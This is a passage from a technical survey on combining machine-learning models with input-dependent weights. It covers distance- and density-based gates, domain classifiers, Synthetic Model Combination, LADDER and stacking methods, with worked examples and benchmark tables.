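where $z_{(k)}$ is the k-th closest training point. Using the k-th instead of the closest makes the result less sensitive to a single stray example. In the case of two clusters at 0 and 10, an input at 5 is now about 5 away from the data, as it should be.

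This measure requires no assumptions about the shape of the data and no matrix inverse. However, the gate must store every training point, or its features, so the measure can't be used where owners can't share their data. Search time is a smaller obstacle, since approximate methods take milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

Deciding whether an input is unfamiliar also requires a threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to compute the k-th neighbour distance for every reference point, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and pick the one that only a chosen share of them exceed. With 1,000 points and a share of 5%, the threshold is the 950th distance. A gate does not need a yes-or-no answer, but such percentiles could put distances from different networks on a common scale.

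Comparing raw distances between models can mislead, because the distances shrink as the amount of data grows. About k of a model's n training points lie within r of x, so the training density there is roughly

$$\hat D(x) \approx \frac{k}{n\, c_d\, r^d},$$

where $c_d r^d$ is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r. With two features, a model with 100 times as much data has neighbours ten times as close at the same density. Choosing k in proportion to n removes the effect. (One might prefer to keep it, since a model with more data near x is often better there.) The power d causes trouble in high dimensions. With 128 features, a 5% difference in r becomes a 500-fold difference in estimated density.

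### Kernel density estimates

As a formula, the kernel density estimate from the review experiments is

$$\hat D_k(x) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} K_\sigma(x, x_i).$$

Here $K_\sigma$ is the bump centred on training input $x_i$, usually a normal density, with a width σ that the user must choose. Too small a width leaves gaps between the training points, and too large a width blurs neighbouring domains together. Each evaluation uses all the training inputs. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, the estimate can follow any shape. It works well in a few dimensions with enough data.

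A Gaussian bump fails on inputs with many features. Suppose an image of 784 pixels differs from its nearest training image by a modest 1.5σ in every pixel. The bump is then $e^{-784 \times 1.5^2/2} = e^{-882}$ of its peak, or about $10^{-383}$, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Working with logarithms avoids the rounding, but the gate is still very sensitive to small differences in distance. If another model's nearest image is 1% further away in squared distance, its bump is smaller by a factor of almost 7,000.

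### A classifier that predicts the domain

The gate needs only the ratios between the densities, and one can learn these without estimating any density. Cortes and colleagues pool unlabelled inputs from all the domains, in equal numbers, and train a classifier to predict which domain each input came from. Its output Q(k|x) is the probability that x belongs to domain k. With $D(x)$ as the average density over the K domains, Bayes' rule gives $D_k(x) = K\,Q(k|x)\,D(x)$, and both K and D(x) cancel from the weights:

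$$w_k(x) = \frac{z_k D_k(x)}{\sum_j z_j D_j(x)} = \frac{z_k\, Q(k|x)}{\sum_j z_j\, Q(j|x)}.$$

If the samples differ in size, the factors no longer cancel, but adjusting the z's corrects for this. The guarantee for density weights therefore still applies, with the classifier's errors replacing the density errors.

The ratio is often much simpler than the densities. The ratio of N(5, 3.5²) to N(15, 3.5²) is $e^{0.816(10-x)}$, so a logistic regression with two fitted parameters can represent the gate exactly. If the domains also had a hundred other features with the same distribution in both, a density estimate would have to model all of them, while the classifier could learn to ignore them.

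Cortes and colleagues prove an error bound for each approach. With m unlabelled inputs across K domains, the classifier's bound improves with m, because every input helps to train the one classifier. The bound for kernel estimates improves only with m/K, the number of inputs per domain. It also contains the ratio between the kernel's highest and lowest values, which has no upper limit for a Gaussian kernel. The kernel bound grows with the fourth root of ε, the base models' loss on their own domains, while the classifier's bound grows with Kε. For a loss of 0.01 out of a possible 1 and four domains, these factors are 0.32 and 0.04. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so they suggest which method is safer but don't show how much the methods' errors differ in practice.

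In experiments on product reviews, the classifier had a lower error than equal weights for ten of eleven targets. The exception was DVD reviews alone, where the errors were nearly equal (1.76 against 1.75). On digits, its mean accuracy was 95.4%, compared with 94.7% for density weights. It also matched the accuracy of the network trained on each of the three collections, which removes the shortfall of about a point on house numbers and USPS. The digit comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Cortes and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images per domain to fit z and took the density results from the earlier paper, which had used 200.

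A third task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with one model for people with doctorates and one for everyone else. With 400 training samples per domain, the classifier raised accuracy on people without doctorates from 76.4% to 80.5%. The two methods were equally accurate on people with doctorates.

Because D(x) cancels, the classifier measures only how likely each domain is relative to the others, not whether x is close to any of them. It may therefore assign a weight of 0.99 to a model whose training data is very far from x. Training the classifier also requires pooling inputs from every domain, and adding a base model requires retraining it.

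### Synthetic Model Combination

Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *Synthetic Model Combination*, designed a method for cases where the owners share only their models and a few summary statistics. It uses no labels and builds the gate in three steps.

The method starts by estimating a density for each model's training inputs. If the model's owner provides sample inputs, a kernel density estimate is sufficient. If a medical paper reports only the mean and variance of its patients' age and weight, the method uses a normal distribution with those values.

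Next it learns a space with few dimensions, to avoid the problem with kernel estimates on many features. An encoder h maps each input to a point in this space, and a decoder g maps the point back. At every training step the method draws one example $x_j$ from each model's density, adds the unlabelled test inputs, and reduces the sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_x \lVert g(h(x)) - x\rVert^2 + \beta \lVert h(x)\rVert^2,$$

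$$L_{\text{con}} = \sum_{i,j} \big(1 - \Delta_{ij}\big)\, \lVert h(x_i) - h(x_j)\rVert^2,$$

$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\tfrac12 \sum_{i \ne j} \lVert h(x_i) - h(x_j)\rVert^2.$$

The reconstruction loss keeps enough information in the small space to recover the input, and its β term stops the points from spreading without limit. In the connection loss, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference between the predictions of models i and j at $x_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This loss pulls together the domains of models that agree there. Chan and van der Schaar reason that models making random mistakes seldom agree, so agreement suggests overlapping training data. The separation loss pushes all the domains apart. Adding the connection and separation losses gives each pair a factor of $\tfrac12 - \Delta_{ij}$, so two domains attract each other when their models' predictions differ by less than half the maximum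 and repel otherwise.

Finally, the method estimates each model's density $p_k$ in the new space and computes

$$w_k(x) = \frac{p_k(h(x)) + \gamma}{\sum_j \big(p_j(h(x)) + \gamma\big)}.$$

This is the density rule with equal z's and the small constant γ in place of the uniform term. The sum of the densities also serves as a warning signal, because a low value means x is far from every domain.

Chan and van der Schaar first tested the gate on a noisy sine curve, with one network trained on inputs drawn from N(5, 3.5²) and another on inputs drawn from N(15, 3.5²). The gate followed the curve across both domains, unlike the fixed averages. When the domains were identical, all the ensembles did equally well.

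A harder test used ten classifiers trained on the MNIST digits, each with a training set consisting mostly of a single digit. On the raw 784 pixels, every test image had zero density under every model, even with all the training images available. In a learned two-dimensional space, most test images had non-zero density under at least one model. AUROC here is the probability that the ensemble gives a higher score for a digit to an image that shows it than to one that doesn't; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.83 with three sample images per model and about 0.97 with all of them. Adding the two special losses to the reconstruction loss raised AUROC only from 0.969 to 0.972.

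This test overstates how well the method works because each domain consists mostly of one digit. Identifying an image's domain is therefore nearly the same as recognizing the digit, so the gate does most of the classifying itself.

The medical test is more realistic. The aim is to predict a patient's total exposure to vancomycin, an antibiotic whose dose doctors adjust to the patient. Chan and van der Schaar combined six published models, each developed on a different group, such as extremely obese patients, trauma patients or patients recovering from heart surgery. The gate used only the published statistics on age, height, weight, sex and kidney function. The table gives the relative error for patients with zero to four blood measurements.

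| Blood measurements | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single model | 83.3% | 47.3% | 40.9% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Best single model | 32.7% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| Synthetic Model Combination | 41.8% | 22.1% | 19.6% | 15.2% | 12.8% |

With two or more blood measurements, the gate beat even the best single model. It lost to that model narrowly with one measurement and clearly with none, because distance doesn't measure a model's quality. Without blood measurements, three of the six models had errors above 75%, and the gate still gave them large weights for patients who resembled their training groups. Chan and van der Schaar suggest averaging the distance weights with weights based on overall accuracy, but that requires some labelled patients.

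The choice of patients also favored the method. They came from a simulation in which, for example, few of the patients generated by the model for obese people were obese. Chan and van der Schaar therefore kept only the patients who best matched the patient group of the model that generated them. This is defensible if doctors use each model on its own kind of patient, but it builds the gate's central assumption into the test.

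### Choosing the feature space

All of these measures depend on the features used to compute them. Raw inputs work well when they are few and all relevant. For the heating network, Boca de Giuli and colleagues note that inputs such as demand differ a lot between seasons, while the temperatures and flows that the controller regulates may hardly change. A distance based on those outputs would not reflect the change of season.

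Measuring distances between images or between texts requires a learned representation, and each base model already has one. But distances computed from each model's own features are in different units. This problem appeared in the 2018 digit experiments, where Cortes and colleagues avoided it by joining the features of all three networks into one vector and training the domain classifier on that.

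Features learned for predicting labels may also discard the information that distinguishes the domains. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore train two encoders, one for the content that determines the label and one for the style of the domain, such as lighting or background. On satellite images, a simple classifier identified an image's year from its style features 63.6% of the time and from its content features 56.2% of the time. Content and style were still far from fully separated, since the style features predicted the label almost as well as the content features did (95.9% against 96.5%).

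### The distance of a whole target domain

Jiang and colleagues' method, LADDER, measures how far an entire target domain is from each source domain. It shares both encoders among all the domains and trains a separate final classifier for each source domain on the content features. It also stores a sample of style vectors for each source. It then computes the style vectors of a batch of unlabelled target inputs and compares them with each source's sample, using an approximation to the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For the sets {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, it is 3.

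The few closest sources get weights proportional to $e^{-d_k/\tau}$, where $d_k$ is the distance to source k, and the rest get zero. A smaller τ concentrates more of the weight on the closest source. The weights vary between target domains but are the same for every input within a domain.

Using a whole domain helps because a batch can reveal things that no single input can. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the label rule shifts gradually across nine source domains, and so does the variance of two style features. That variance can be estimated well from a thousand draws but hardly at all from one. A gate cannot detect a change in the label rule from inputs alone, but the style variance can partly make up for this if domains with similar styles have similar rules, which is LADDER's main assumption. The satellite data give this assumption some support. Across 55 pairs of years, a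 larger style distance tended to go with a larger loss when a classifier from one year was tested on the other (rank correlation 0.53).

Two benchmarks allow a comparison with weights computed separately for each image. One has satellite images of 62 types of land use, with years as source domains. The other has photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras, with 64 camera locations as source domains. All the methods start from ResNet-50, a modest image network.

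| Weights | Satellite accuracy | Animal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (one model trained on all sources) | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| Equal | 49.7% | 44.4% |
| From a domain classifier, per image | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| From a domain classifier, averaged per camera | not tested | 59.2% |
| LADDER, whole test set as one domain | 50.2% | 41.2% |
| LADDER, each camera as one domain | not tested | 61.7% |

The choice of weights made almost no difference on satellite images, where LADDER's 0.2-point lead over per-image weights is within the noise. On animal images, both the choice of weights and the definition of a domain mattered a lot. Treating the whole test set as one domain mixed many different cameras into a summary that matched none of them, and accuracy fell below that of equal weights. With one summary per camera, LADDER beat the per-camera average of the domain classifier by 2.5 points (interval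 0.5 to 4.5 over five training runs).

However, overall accuracy gives more weight to common species. On macro F1, which counts every species equally, per-image weights did better, at 14.4% against 11.6%. LADDER also depends partly on labels, because Jiang and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose τ and the number of sources.

The gate needs only 55 MiB of storage for the 64 cameras, including the final classifiers. It also needs a batch of inputs that all come from one domain, which is harder to provide. In the simulation, a single target input left LADDER close to equal weights, but ten were enough for an improvement. With 1,000 inputs, accuracy was 73.0% on a target between the sources, compared with 49.6% for equal weights, and 85.8% on a target just beyond them, compared with 38.7%.

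## Learning the weights from labelled examples

A gate based only on distance can't separate good models from bad ones, as the vancomycin test showed. With labelled examples, one can fit the weights to the models' errors and measure how strongly those errors are related to distance.

### The ideal weights

Suppose one knew how large each model's errors tend to be on inputs like x. Let the error of model k, $f_k - y$, have mean zero there and variance $\sigma_k^2(x)$, and let the errors of different models be independent. The combination's error then has variance $\sum_k w_k^2 \sigma_k^2$, and the weights that minimise it are

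$$w_k(x) = \frac{1/\sigma_k^2(x)}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2(x)}.$$

For variances of 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the better model's variance of 1. Equal weights give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better model alone.

Models that share data or design often make similar errors. If the errors of two models have covariance c, the best weight on model 1 is

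$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - c}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, c is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1, so model 1 gets 3/3, or all the weight. Model 2 is as accurate as before, but it no longer helps. At higher correlations, the formula gives model 2 a negative weight. At 0.8, weights of 4/3 and −1/3 reduce the variance from 1 to 0.8, because subtracting some of model 2's larger error cancels part of model 1's. Non-negative weights rule out this reduction, but they keep the combined prediction within the range of the base predictions.

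A frozen model's error at one exact input is a fixed number, apart from noise in the label. In practice $\sigma_k^2(x)$ therefore has to be the mean squared error over inputs similar to x, which includes any bias. Label noise adds the same amount to every variance and covariance, so it cancels from the two-model formula, but it doesn't cancel if each model is weighted by the inverse of its observed squared error. With a noise variance of 10, the variances of 1 and 4 become 11 and 14, and the weight on the better model falls from 0.8 to 0.56.

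These formulas don't include distance, which is useful only for predicting the local error and the correlation between the models' errors. The inverse-distance rule for the heating network is the inverse-variance rule with $T_k^2$ in place of $\sigma_k^2$. It is the right rule if the models' errors are independent and every model's mean squared error grows in proportion to its squared distance, at the same rate. Independence is doubtful far from the data. For example, the two straight lines fitted to $y = x^2$ were both too low by the same amount in the gap between their training ranges.

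### A gate that learns the effect of distance

Instead of assuming how error grows with distance, one can learn it. A simple gate for this is

$$w_k(x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(a_k - b_k d_k(x)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(a_j - b_j d_j(x)\big)},$$

where $d_k(x)$ is any measure of distance from model k's training data. The number $a_k$ reflects the model's general quality, and $b_k$ sets how fast its weight falls with distance. Only the differences between the a's matter, so K models need just 2K − 1 fitted numbers.

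Apart from the uniform term, density weighting with normal distributions is the special case with $d_k = T_k^2/2$, $b_k = 1$ and $a_k = \log z_k - \tfrac12 \log\det\Sigma_k$. The learned gate can depart from these values if a model stays accurate on labelled examples far from its training data. The gate can also be useful when all the base models share one training set. Their distances are then equal, but if one model loses accuracy faster with distance than another, their $b_k$ will differ and the weights will still change with $x$.

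To fit the gate, one can maximise the log of the probability that the combination gives to the true labels. Suppose two models give the true label of one example probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and their weights are equal. The combination gives it 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Model 1 contributes 0.3 of that, a share of 0.75, and model 2 contributes the remaining 0.25. These shares are the models' responsibilities, $r_k$. Differentiating the log-probability gives

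$$\frac{\partial \log \bar f}{\partial a_k} = r_k - w_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \bar f}{\partial b_k} = -d_k\,(r_k - w_k).$$

Let the distances be 2 for model 1 and 1 for model 2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Responsibility | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Gradient for a | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient for b | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The gradient for $b_1$ is negative, so the update lowers $b_1$, and model 1 then loses less weight as inputs get further from its training data. For example, suppose $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 0.5$ and $b_1 = b_2 = 0.5$, which make the two weights equal on this example. A step of 0.1 times the gradient lowers $b_1$ to 0.45 and raises $b_2$ to 0.525. Model 1's weight on this example rises to 0.54, and the probability of the true label rises from 0.40 to 0.42.

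In this example the more distant model was the better one, which a fixed distance rule would have got wrong. One label is weak evidence, though, and the fit depends on the sum of such gradients over many examples. (If the b's may go below zero, a run of examples like this can produce a gate that favours models for being far away. Restricting them to non-negative values prevents that.)

Published methods mostly learn the weights from other information about x. They differ in the form of the gate, what they optimise and how they avoid fitting noise.

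### Accuracy among the nearest labelled examples

The method of Woods and colleagues, which lets the locally most accurate classifier decide, has no training step. Let N(x) be the n labelled examples closest to x. The local accuracy of classifier k is

$$A_k(x) = \frac1n \sum_{i \in N(x)} \mathbf 1\big[f_k(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

the fraction of those examples that it gets right. For models that predict numbers, one could use the mean squared error in the neighbourhood instead and plug it into the inverse-variance rule.

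The only way to reduce the noise in a local accuracy estimate is to use a larger neighbourhood, but this brings in examples that are less like x. Slavutsky and colleagues use 50 neighbours when they test a version of this method. For a classifier with a true local accuracy of 80%, an estimate from 50 examples has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, and one from 10 examples has a standard error of 13. Two classifiers a few points apart are therefore hard to rank.

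### Linear weights

A regression can pool information from all the labelled examples instead of just the nearest ones. Sill, Takacs and colleagues (2009), in *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking*, make each weight a linear function of chosen features $g_m(x)$, one of which is always 1:

$$w_k(x) = \sum_m v_{km}\, g_m(x), \qquad \bar f(x) = \sum_{k,m} v_{km}\, g_m(x)\, f_k(x).$$

The combined prediction is linear in the v's, so linear regression on the products of features and base predictions can find them. The fit minimises squared error plus a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared v's, which keeps the v's small. It uses base predictions for examples that the base models were not trained on. With 10 models, 26 features and 162,731 examples, the fit took 95 seconds on one core of a then-current processor.

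The method came from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how many stars, from 1 to 5, customers would give to films. Sill and colleagues combined 119 models using 24 features and a constant. This gave almost 3,000 coefficients, which they fitted to about 1.4 million ratings. The test error fell by 0.2%, from 0.8634 stars with fixed weights to 0.8614. That gain mattered in a contest where the top two teams tied on test error, but elsewhere it might not justify the effort of designing features.

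Several of the features are counts, such as the number of ratings a film has or a customer has given. These counts measure how much training data the base models had near x, so they are similar to training density. All the models learned from the same ratings, so density alone could not have distinguished between them, but the regression could learn which models lose the most accuracy when ratings are scarce.

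Adding the 24 features to the regression as plain inputs helped less, because that shifts the final prediction without changing the models' weights. By the errors Sill and colleagues report, the gain on cross-validated data was about half as large, although they describe it in the text as one basis point (0.0001 stars).

Wakayama and Sugasawa (2024), in *Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent Stacking*, replace hand-made features with smooth bumps:

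$$w_k(x) = \mu_k + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \gamma_{km}\, \phi_m(x).$$

Each $\phi_m$ is a bump around one centre, and a clustering algorithm places the centres where the data is. The objective is again squared error on held-out predictions plus a ridge penalty, this time on the γ's only. The fitting procedure estimates a separate penalty strength for each base model along with the weights. A strong penalty shrinks that model's weight towards the constant $\mu_k$.

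Their main test predicts land prices around Tokyo. The base models are regressions fitted separately for each railway station, each ward and each prefecture. The weights are built from 100 bump-shaped functions of longitude, latitude and time. The training data has 186,149 sales from August 2018 to September 2022, and the test data has 8,768 from the following three months.

| Predictor | Mean absolute error, as % of price |
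|---|---|
| Prefecture model | 34.9 |
| Ward model | 23.8 |
| Station model | 19.6 |
| Equal weights | 18.3 |
| Fixed weights from stacking | 17.2 |
| Weights that vary with place and time | 16.5 |

Stacking with varying weights had an error 3.1 points lower than the best single model's, while fixed stacking had an error 2.4 points lower. In two of the four spatial simulations by Wakayama and Sugasawa, fixed stacking did as well as varying weights because one base model was best almost everywhere. The learned weights in those two simulations hardly varied.

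Neither method requires the weights to be non-negative or to sum to one, so both can exploit correlated errors, as in the example with weights of 4/3 and −1/3. Away from the labelled examples, a weight that is linear in a feature keeps growing as the feature does, and the combined prediction may end up far outside the range of the base predictions. The bumps instead fade to zero there, which returns every weight to its constant $\mu_k$.

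### Positive weights with pooling between regions

Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, keep the weights positive by using the same exponential form as the distance gate above. Their starting point is an input that falls into one of J regions, such as the states of a country. Model k has a score $\alpha_{jk}$ in region j, and its weight there is $e^{\alpha_{jk}}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all the models. The fit uses

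$$\sum_i \log \sum_k w_k(x_i)\, p_{k,-i} \;+\; \log(\text{prior}),$$

where $p_{k,-i}$ is the probability (or density) that model k gives to the label $y_i$ when its own training data leaves out example i.

An example shows why weights should vary even between models trained on the same data. The label is 1 with probability x, and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model A always gives label 1 a probability of 0.5, and model B gives it $\sqrt{x}$. Model B has the better average log score, −0.58 against −0.69. But model A is better for x between 0.25 and 0.67, and using it there and model B elsewhere raises the average score by about 0.03.

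A gate with too much freedom fits noise. Suppose every label is a fair coin flip, and one model gives heads a probability of 0.5 while another gives 0.7. The second model scores higher on every example that lands heads. A gate that can treat each input separately will choose the second model for all of those examples, even though the first model gives the correct probability for every input.

Yao and colleagues limit this freedom with a prior. The scores of model $k$ across regions follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the method estimates both. If $\sigma_k$ is close to zero, the regions share one set of weights, as in ordinary stacking. If $\sigma_k$ is very large, each region's weights are estimated separately.

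The effect is largest in regions with little data. Suppose there are two models, and the scores have a shared mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the examples in one region give model 1 an estimated score of 2 with a standard error of 2, a normal approximation shrinks the score to 0.4, which lowers the model's weight from 0.88 to 0.60. In a region with enough data for a standard error of 0.2, the score shrinks only to 1.92 and the weight to 0.87.

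The amount of pooling can't be learned by maximising the objective, because the prior density is infinite when all the regions have identical scores and $\sigma_k$ is zero. An optimiser would therefore always return fixed weights. Yao and colleagues instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method, to draw many plausible sets of weights, which they then average.

For continuous inputs, the score is a sum of features with fitted coefficients. Yao and colleagues recommend two features per input variable, its distance above the median and its distance below. They intend these to roughly approximate the log of the training density, reasoning that a model predicts better where it had more training data. The result closely resembles the distance gate, with a separate slope on each side of the median. They advise against using many features because each example gives only one noisy observation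 of which model is better.

In *Additive stacking for disaggregate electricity demand forecasting*, Capezza, Palumbo and colleagues (2020) use the same exponential form, but with smooth curves as the features and a penalty on how much they bend. They fit the base models to each household separately and the gate to all households together, so that the weights for households with noisy data also draw on data from the others. The combination beat every base model on several measures of error.

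### Input-adaptive Bayesian averaging

Slavutsky and colleagues treat the choice of model at x as an unknown to be inferred. Before seeing any labels, model k has a prior weight $\pi_k(x)$. A neural network then outputs the weights $w_k(x)$, and its training maximises the sum over the labelled examples of

$$\sum_k w_k(x) \log f_k(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_k w_k(x) \log \frac{w_k(x)}{\pi_k(x)}.$$

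The first sum rewards putting weight on models that gave the true label a high probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights are from the prior. The method uses it to guard against overfitting.

For a single example, the best weights are proportional to $\pi_k\, f_k(y \mid x)^{1/\lambda}$. With equal priors and the earlier probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, λ = 1 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the same as the responsibilities. Model 1's weight rises to 0.996 at λ = 0.2, the value used for two of the main experiments, and falls to 0.59 at λ = 3. Slavutsky and colleagues tuned λ separately for each dataset and got values from 0.05 to 3, so the strength of the guard varies widely.

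The prior is the method's main novelty, and it rewards something odd. It is proportional to the exponential of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{y} \log f_k(y \mid x_i) \;+\; \sum_{y} \log f_k(y \mid x),$$

where the inner sums run over all possible labels, not just the true one. With two labels, the term for x is $\log p(1-p)$, where p is the model's probability for label 1. This is highest at p = 0.5. The prior therefore favours whichever model is less sure of its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

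Slavutsky and colleagues illustrate the prior with two logistic models in which the probability of label 1 rises with x at different slopes. Model 2 has a slope of 1 and gives label 1 a probability of 0.73 at x = 1. Model 1 is steeper, and they assume that the training inputs alone favour it by 5 to 1.

| Slope of model 1 | Its probability for label 1 at x = 1 | Its prior weight at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
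| 3 | 0.953 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 0.003 |

If the label at x = 1 is nearly always 1, increasing model 1's slope improves the model but lowers its prior weight. The assumed odds of 5 to 1 also contradict the formula. At every training input, the steeper model is at least as far from 0.5 as the other model, so the training inputs can only lower its weight relative to the other's.

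The prior works against weighting by distance whenever models correctly become less certain away from their training data. It shifts weight from a model that is confident because x lies among its training data to one that is uncertain because x lies far from its own. The prior would help only against models that become overconfident when they extrapolate. In regression, the method averages over a chosen range of possible labels, and the prior favours predictions near the middle of that range.

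The prior may not matter much in practice. During training, the published algorithm treats each example as the new input and all the others as the training inputs. The terms for the new input and the training inputs have the same form, so their total is the same for every example, and so is the prior. At prediction time, the network supplies the weights. As printed, the method is therefore a neural gate regularised towards one fixed set of weights, and anything it learns about x comes from the labels.

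Slavutsky and colleagues also prove that the combination's log score is not much worse than that of the best model at each input. The combination $\bar f$ is at least $w_k f_k$, so $\log \bar f \ge \log f_k + \log w_k$. If a model has a weight of 0.5, the combination's log score is therefore at most 0.69 below that model's. The guarantee is useful, but it holds for any gate that mixes probabilities.

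Their experiments include two standard regression datasets. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain.

| Weights | Bike rentals | California house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Equal | 0.752 | 0.840 |
| Based on overall accuracy | 0.773 | 0.840 |
| Local accuracy (nearest neighbours) | 0.781 | 0.840 |
| Mixture-of-experts gate | 0.706 | 0.778 |
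| Hierarchical stacking | 0.752 | 0.840 |
| Input-adaptive averaging | 0.794 | 0.844 |

The gain on bike rentals is modest but larger than the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about 0.01. The gain on house prices is no larger than the variation between runs. Hierarchical stacking, one of the baselines, matches equal weights to three decimals on both datasets, so it probably hardly moved from its starting point in ten short passes over the data.

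More seriously, Slavutsky and colleagues fitted the base models and all the weighting methods on the same training set. One of the base models for these datasets predicts from the three nearest training examples, weighted by closeness. On a training example, the nearest neighbour is normally the example itself, at distance zero, so the model reproduces the label exactly. A gate fitted to those predictions cannot learn how accurate the model is on new inputs.

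### Neural gates that read the predictions

*The NN-Stacking* (Coscrato, Inácio and Izbicki, 2019) proposes replacing the linear weights of Sill and colleagues with a neural network. The network doesn't need hand-made features, but it has many more parameters to fit.

Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Neural Ensemblers*, go a step further and don't show the gate x at all. Its only input is $z(x)$, the list of the base models' predictions:

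$$w_k(x) = \frac{\exp h_k(z(x))}{\sum_j \exp h_j(z(x))}.$$

The functions $h_k$ come from a small network trained with a log-likelihood objective on validation data that the base models did not use. The same design works for images, text and tables because the gate never handles the raw input. To prevent overfitting, each training step removes each base model with probability 0.75 and divides the weight among those left. This keeps the gate from relying on the few models that happen to look best on the validation data. Results were generally worse with a very high removal rate or with no removal.

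The experiments cover over 240 datasets with precomputed or stored base models. The table shows the log loss (the negative log score) divided by the best single model's log loss, averaged over the datasets of each kind, so values below 1 are improvements. Greedy selection builds a fixed average by repeatedly adding the model that helps most on the validation data.

| Method | Text classifiers | Image classifiers (larger set) | Tabular classification | Tabular regression |
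|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, greedy selection | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Fixed weights, gradient descent | 0.91 | 4.02 | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Neural gate | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Network that outputs the prediction itself | 0.76 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 1.24 |

The gate does much better in every column than fixed weights fitted by gradient descent, but about as well as fixed weights fitted by greedy selection. Pineda Arango and colleagues found that the gate had a significant advantage over greedy selection on the collections whose datasets have many classes. The network in the last row, which isn't limited to weighted averages, was by far the best method on this set of images but did worse than a single model on tabular data.

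A gate whose only inputs are the models' predictions can detect when those predictions differ or have low confidence. But it can't distinguish a confident extrapolation from a confident prediction near the training data if the models give the same outputs in both cases.

### Where distance enters

None of these published methods measures how far x is from each model's own training data. Local accuracy uses the distance from x to the labelled examples. The bumps of Wakayama and Sugasawa use distances to cluster centres, but only to build a smooth function of place and time. The median features of Yao and colleagues and the rating counts of Sill and colleagues come closest to measuring training density, but both describe data that the base models share. The smooth curves of Capezza and colleagues and the network of Slavutsky and colleagues can learn the effect of distance only indirectly, from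 how the errors vary with x.

Distance is easy to add to most of these methods, because they accept any feature of x. If hierarchical stacking uses the distances $d_1(x), \dots, d_K(x)$ as features and each model's score depends only on its own distance, the result is the distance gate from the start of this section, with a prior on its slopes. This gate should need fewer labels than a free function of x, because it has only two parameters per model.

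A distance gate also extrapolates differently. Suppose the labelled examples for the house-price gate are all flats and farmhouses, and the next input is a houseboat. A gate that learned its weights from size and location alone has no labels near this input, but a distance gate can still compute how far the houseboat lies from each model's training data and apply the slopes it has learned. Those slopes may be wrong at such a distance, though a few labelled houseboats would be enough to start checking them.

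## The risk of fitting the weights on the base models' training data

A learned gate needs labelled examples, and often the only ones available are those already used to train the base models. Reusing them distorts any method of fitting weights, because base models look more accurate on their own training data than they are on new inputs. A distance gate has a second problem. The distances in that data are all close to zero, so the fit contains no information about inputs far from the training data.

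### A model that reproduces its training labels

Suppose the true value at x is x itself, and each observed label is one too high or one too low with equal probability. The training set has eight examples (x, y): (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 3), (5, 6), (7, 6), (8, 9), (10, 11) and (11, 10). One base model predicts the label of the nearest training example. The other is a least-squares line, which for these examples is exactly y = x.

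| | Nearest neighbour | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on the training labels | 0 | 1 |
| Mean squared error with each example left out in turn | 5 | 1.9 |
| Expected squared error on new labels at the same inputs | 2 | 1 |
| Weight fitted on the training predictions | 1 | 0 |
| Weight fitted on the left-out predictions | 0 | 1 |

Each training input is its own nearest neighbour, so the first model has no training error and gets all the weight. On new labels it has twice the error of the line, because it repeats the noise in the labels it stored. Leaving out each example in turn and predicting its label reveals the problem. Without the example at 4, the nearest one is at 5, so the model predicts 6 where the label is 3.

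Both left-out errors are too high in this example. Each copy of the line is fitted to only seven of the eight examples, and the noise in neighbouring labels happens to have opposite signs. The ranking and the weights are still right, because no mixture of the two models beats the line alone on new labels.

The problem also affects models that don't memorise anything outright. For example, an ensemble might consist of linear regressions, each of which uses all the features of the previous one plus a few more. Any weighted sum of them is a linear function of the largest model's features, and the largest model is already the best such function on the training data. Least squares therefore gives it all the weight, however useless the extra features are. Wolpert (1992) and Breiman (1996) avoided this by fitting the combination to held-out predictions.

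*AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020), which introduced the open-source system AutoGluon for training and combining models on tables of data, describes a related effect. Fitting the combining step to in-sample predictions creates a covariate shift, because its inputs during fitting are base predictions that match the labels unusually well, and its inputs in use are not. (Zhou and Lin measured how far in-sample estimates overstate the gain from a gate; their figures belong with the later comparison against fixed averages.)

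### Why the effect of distance can't be learned there

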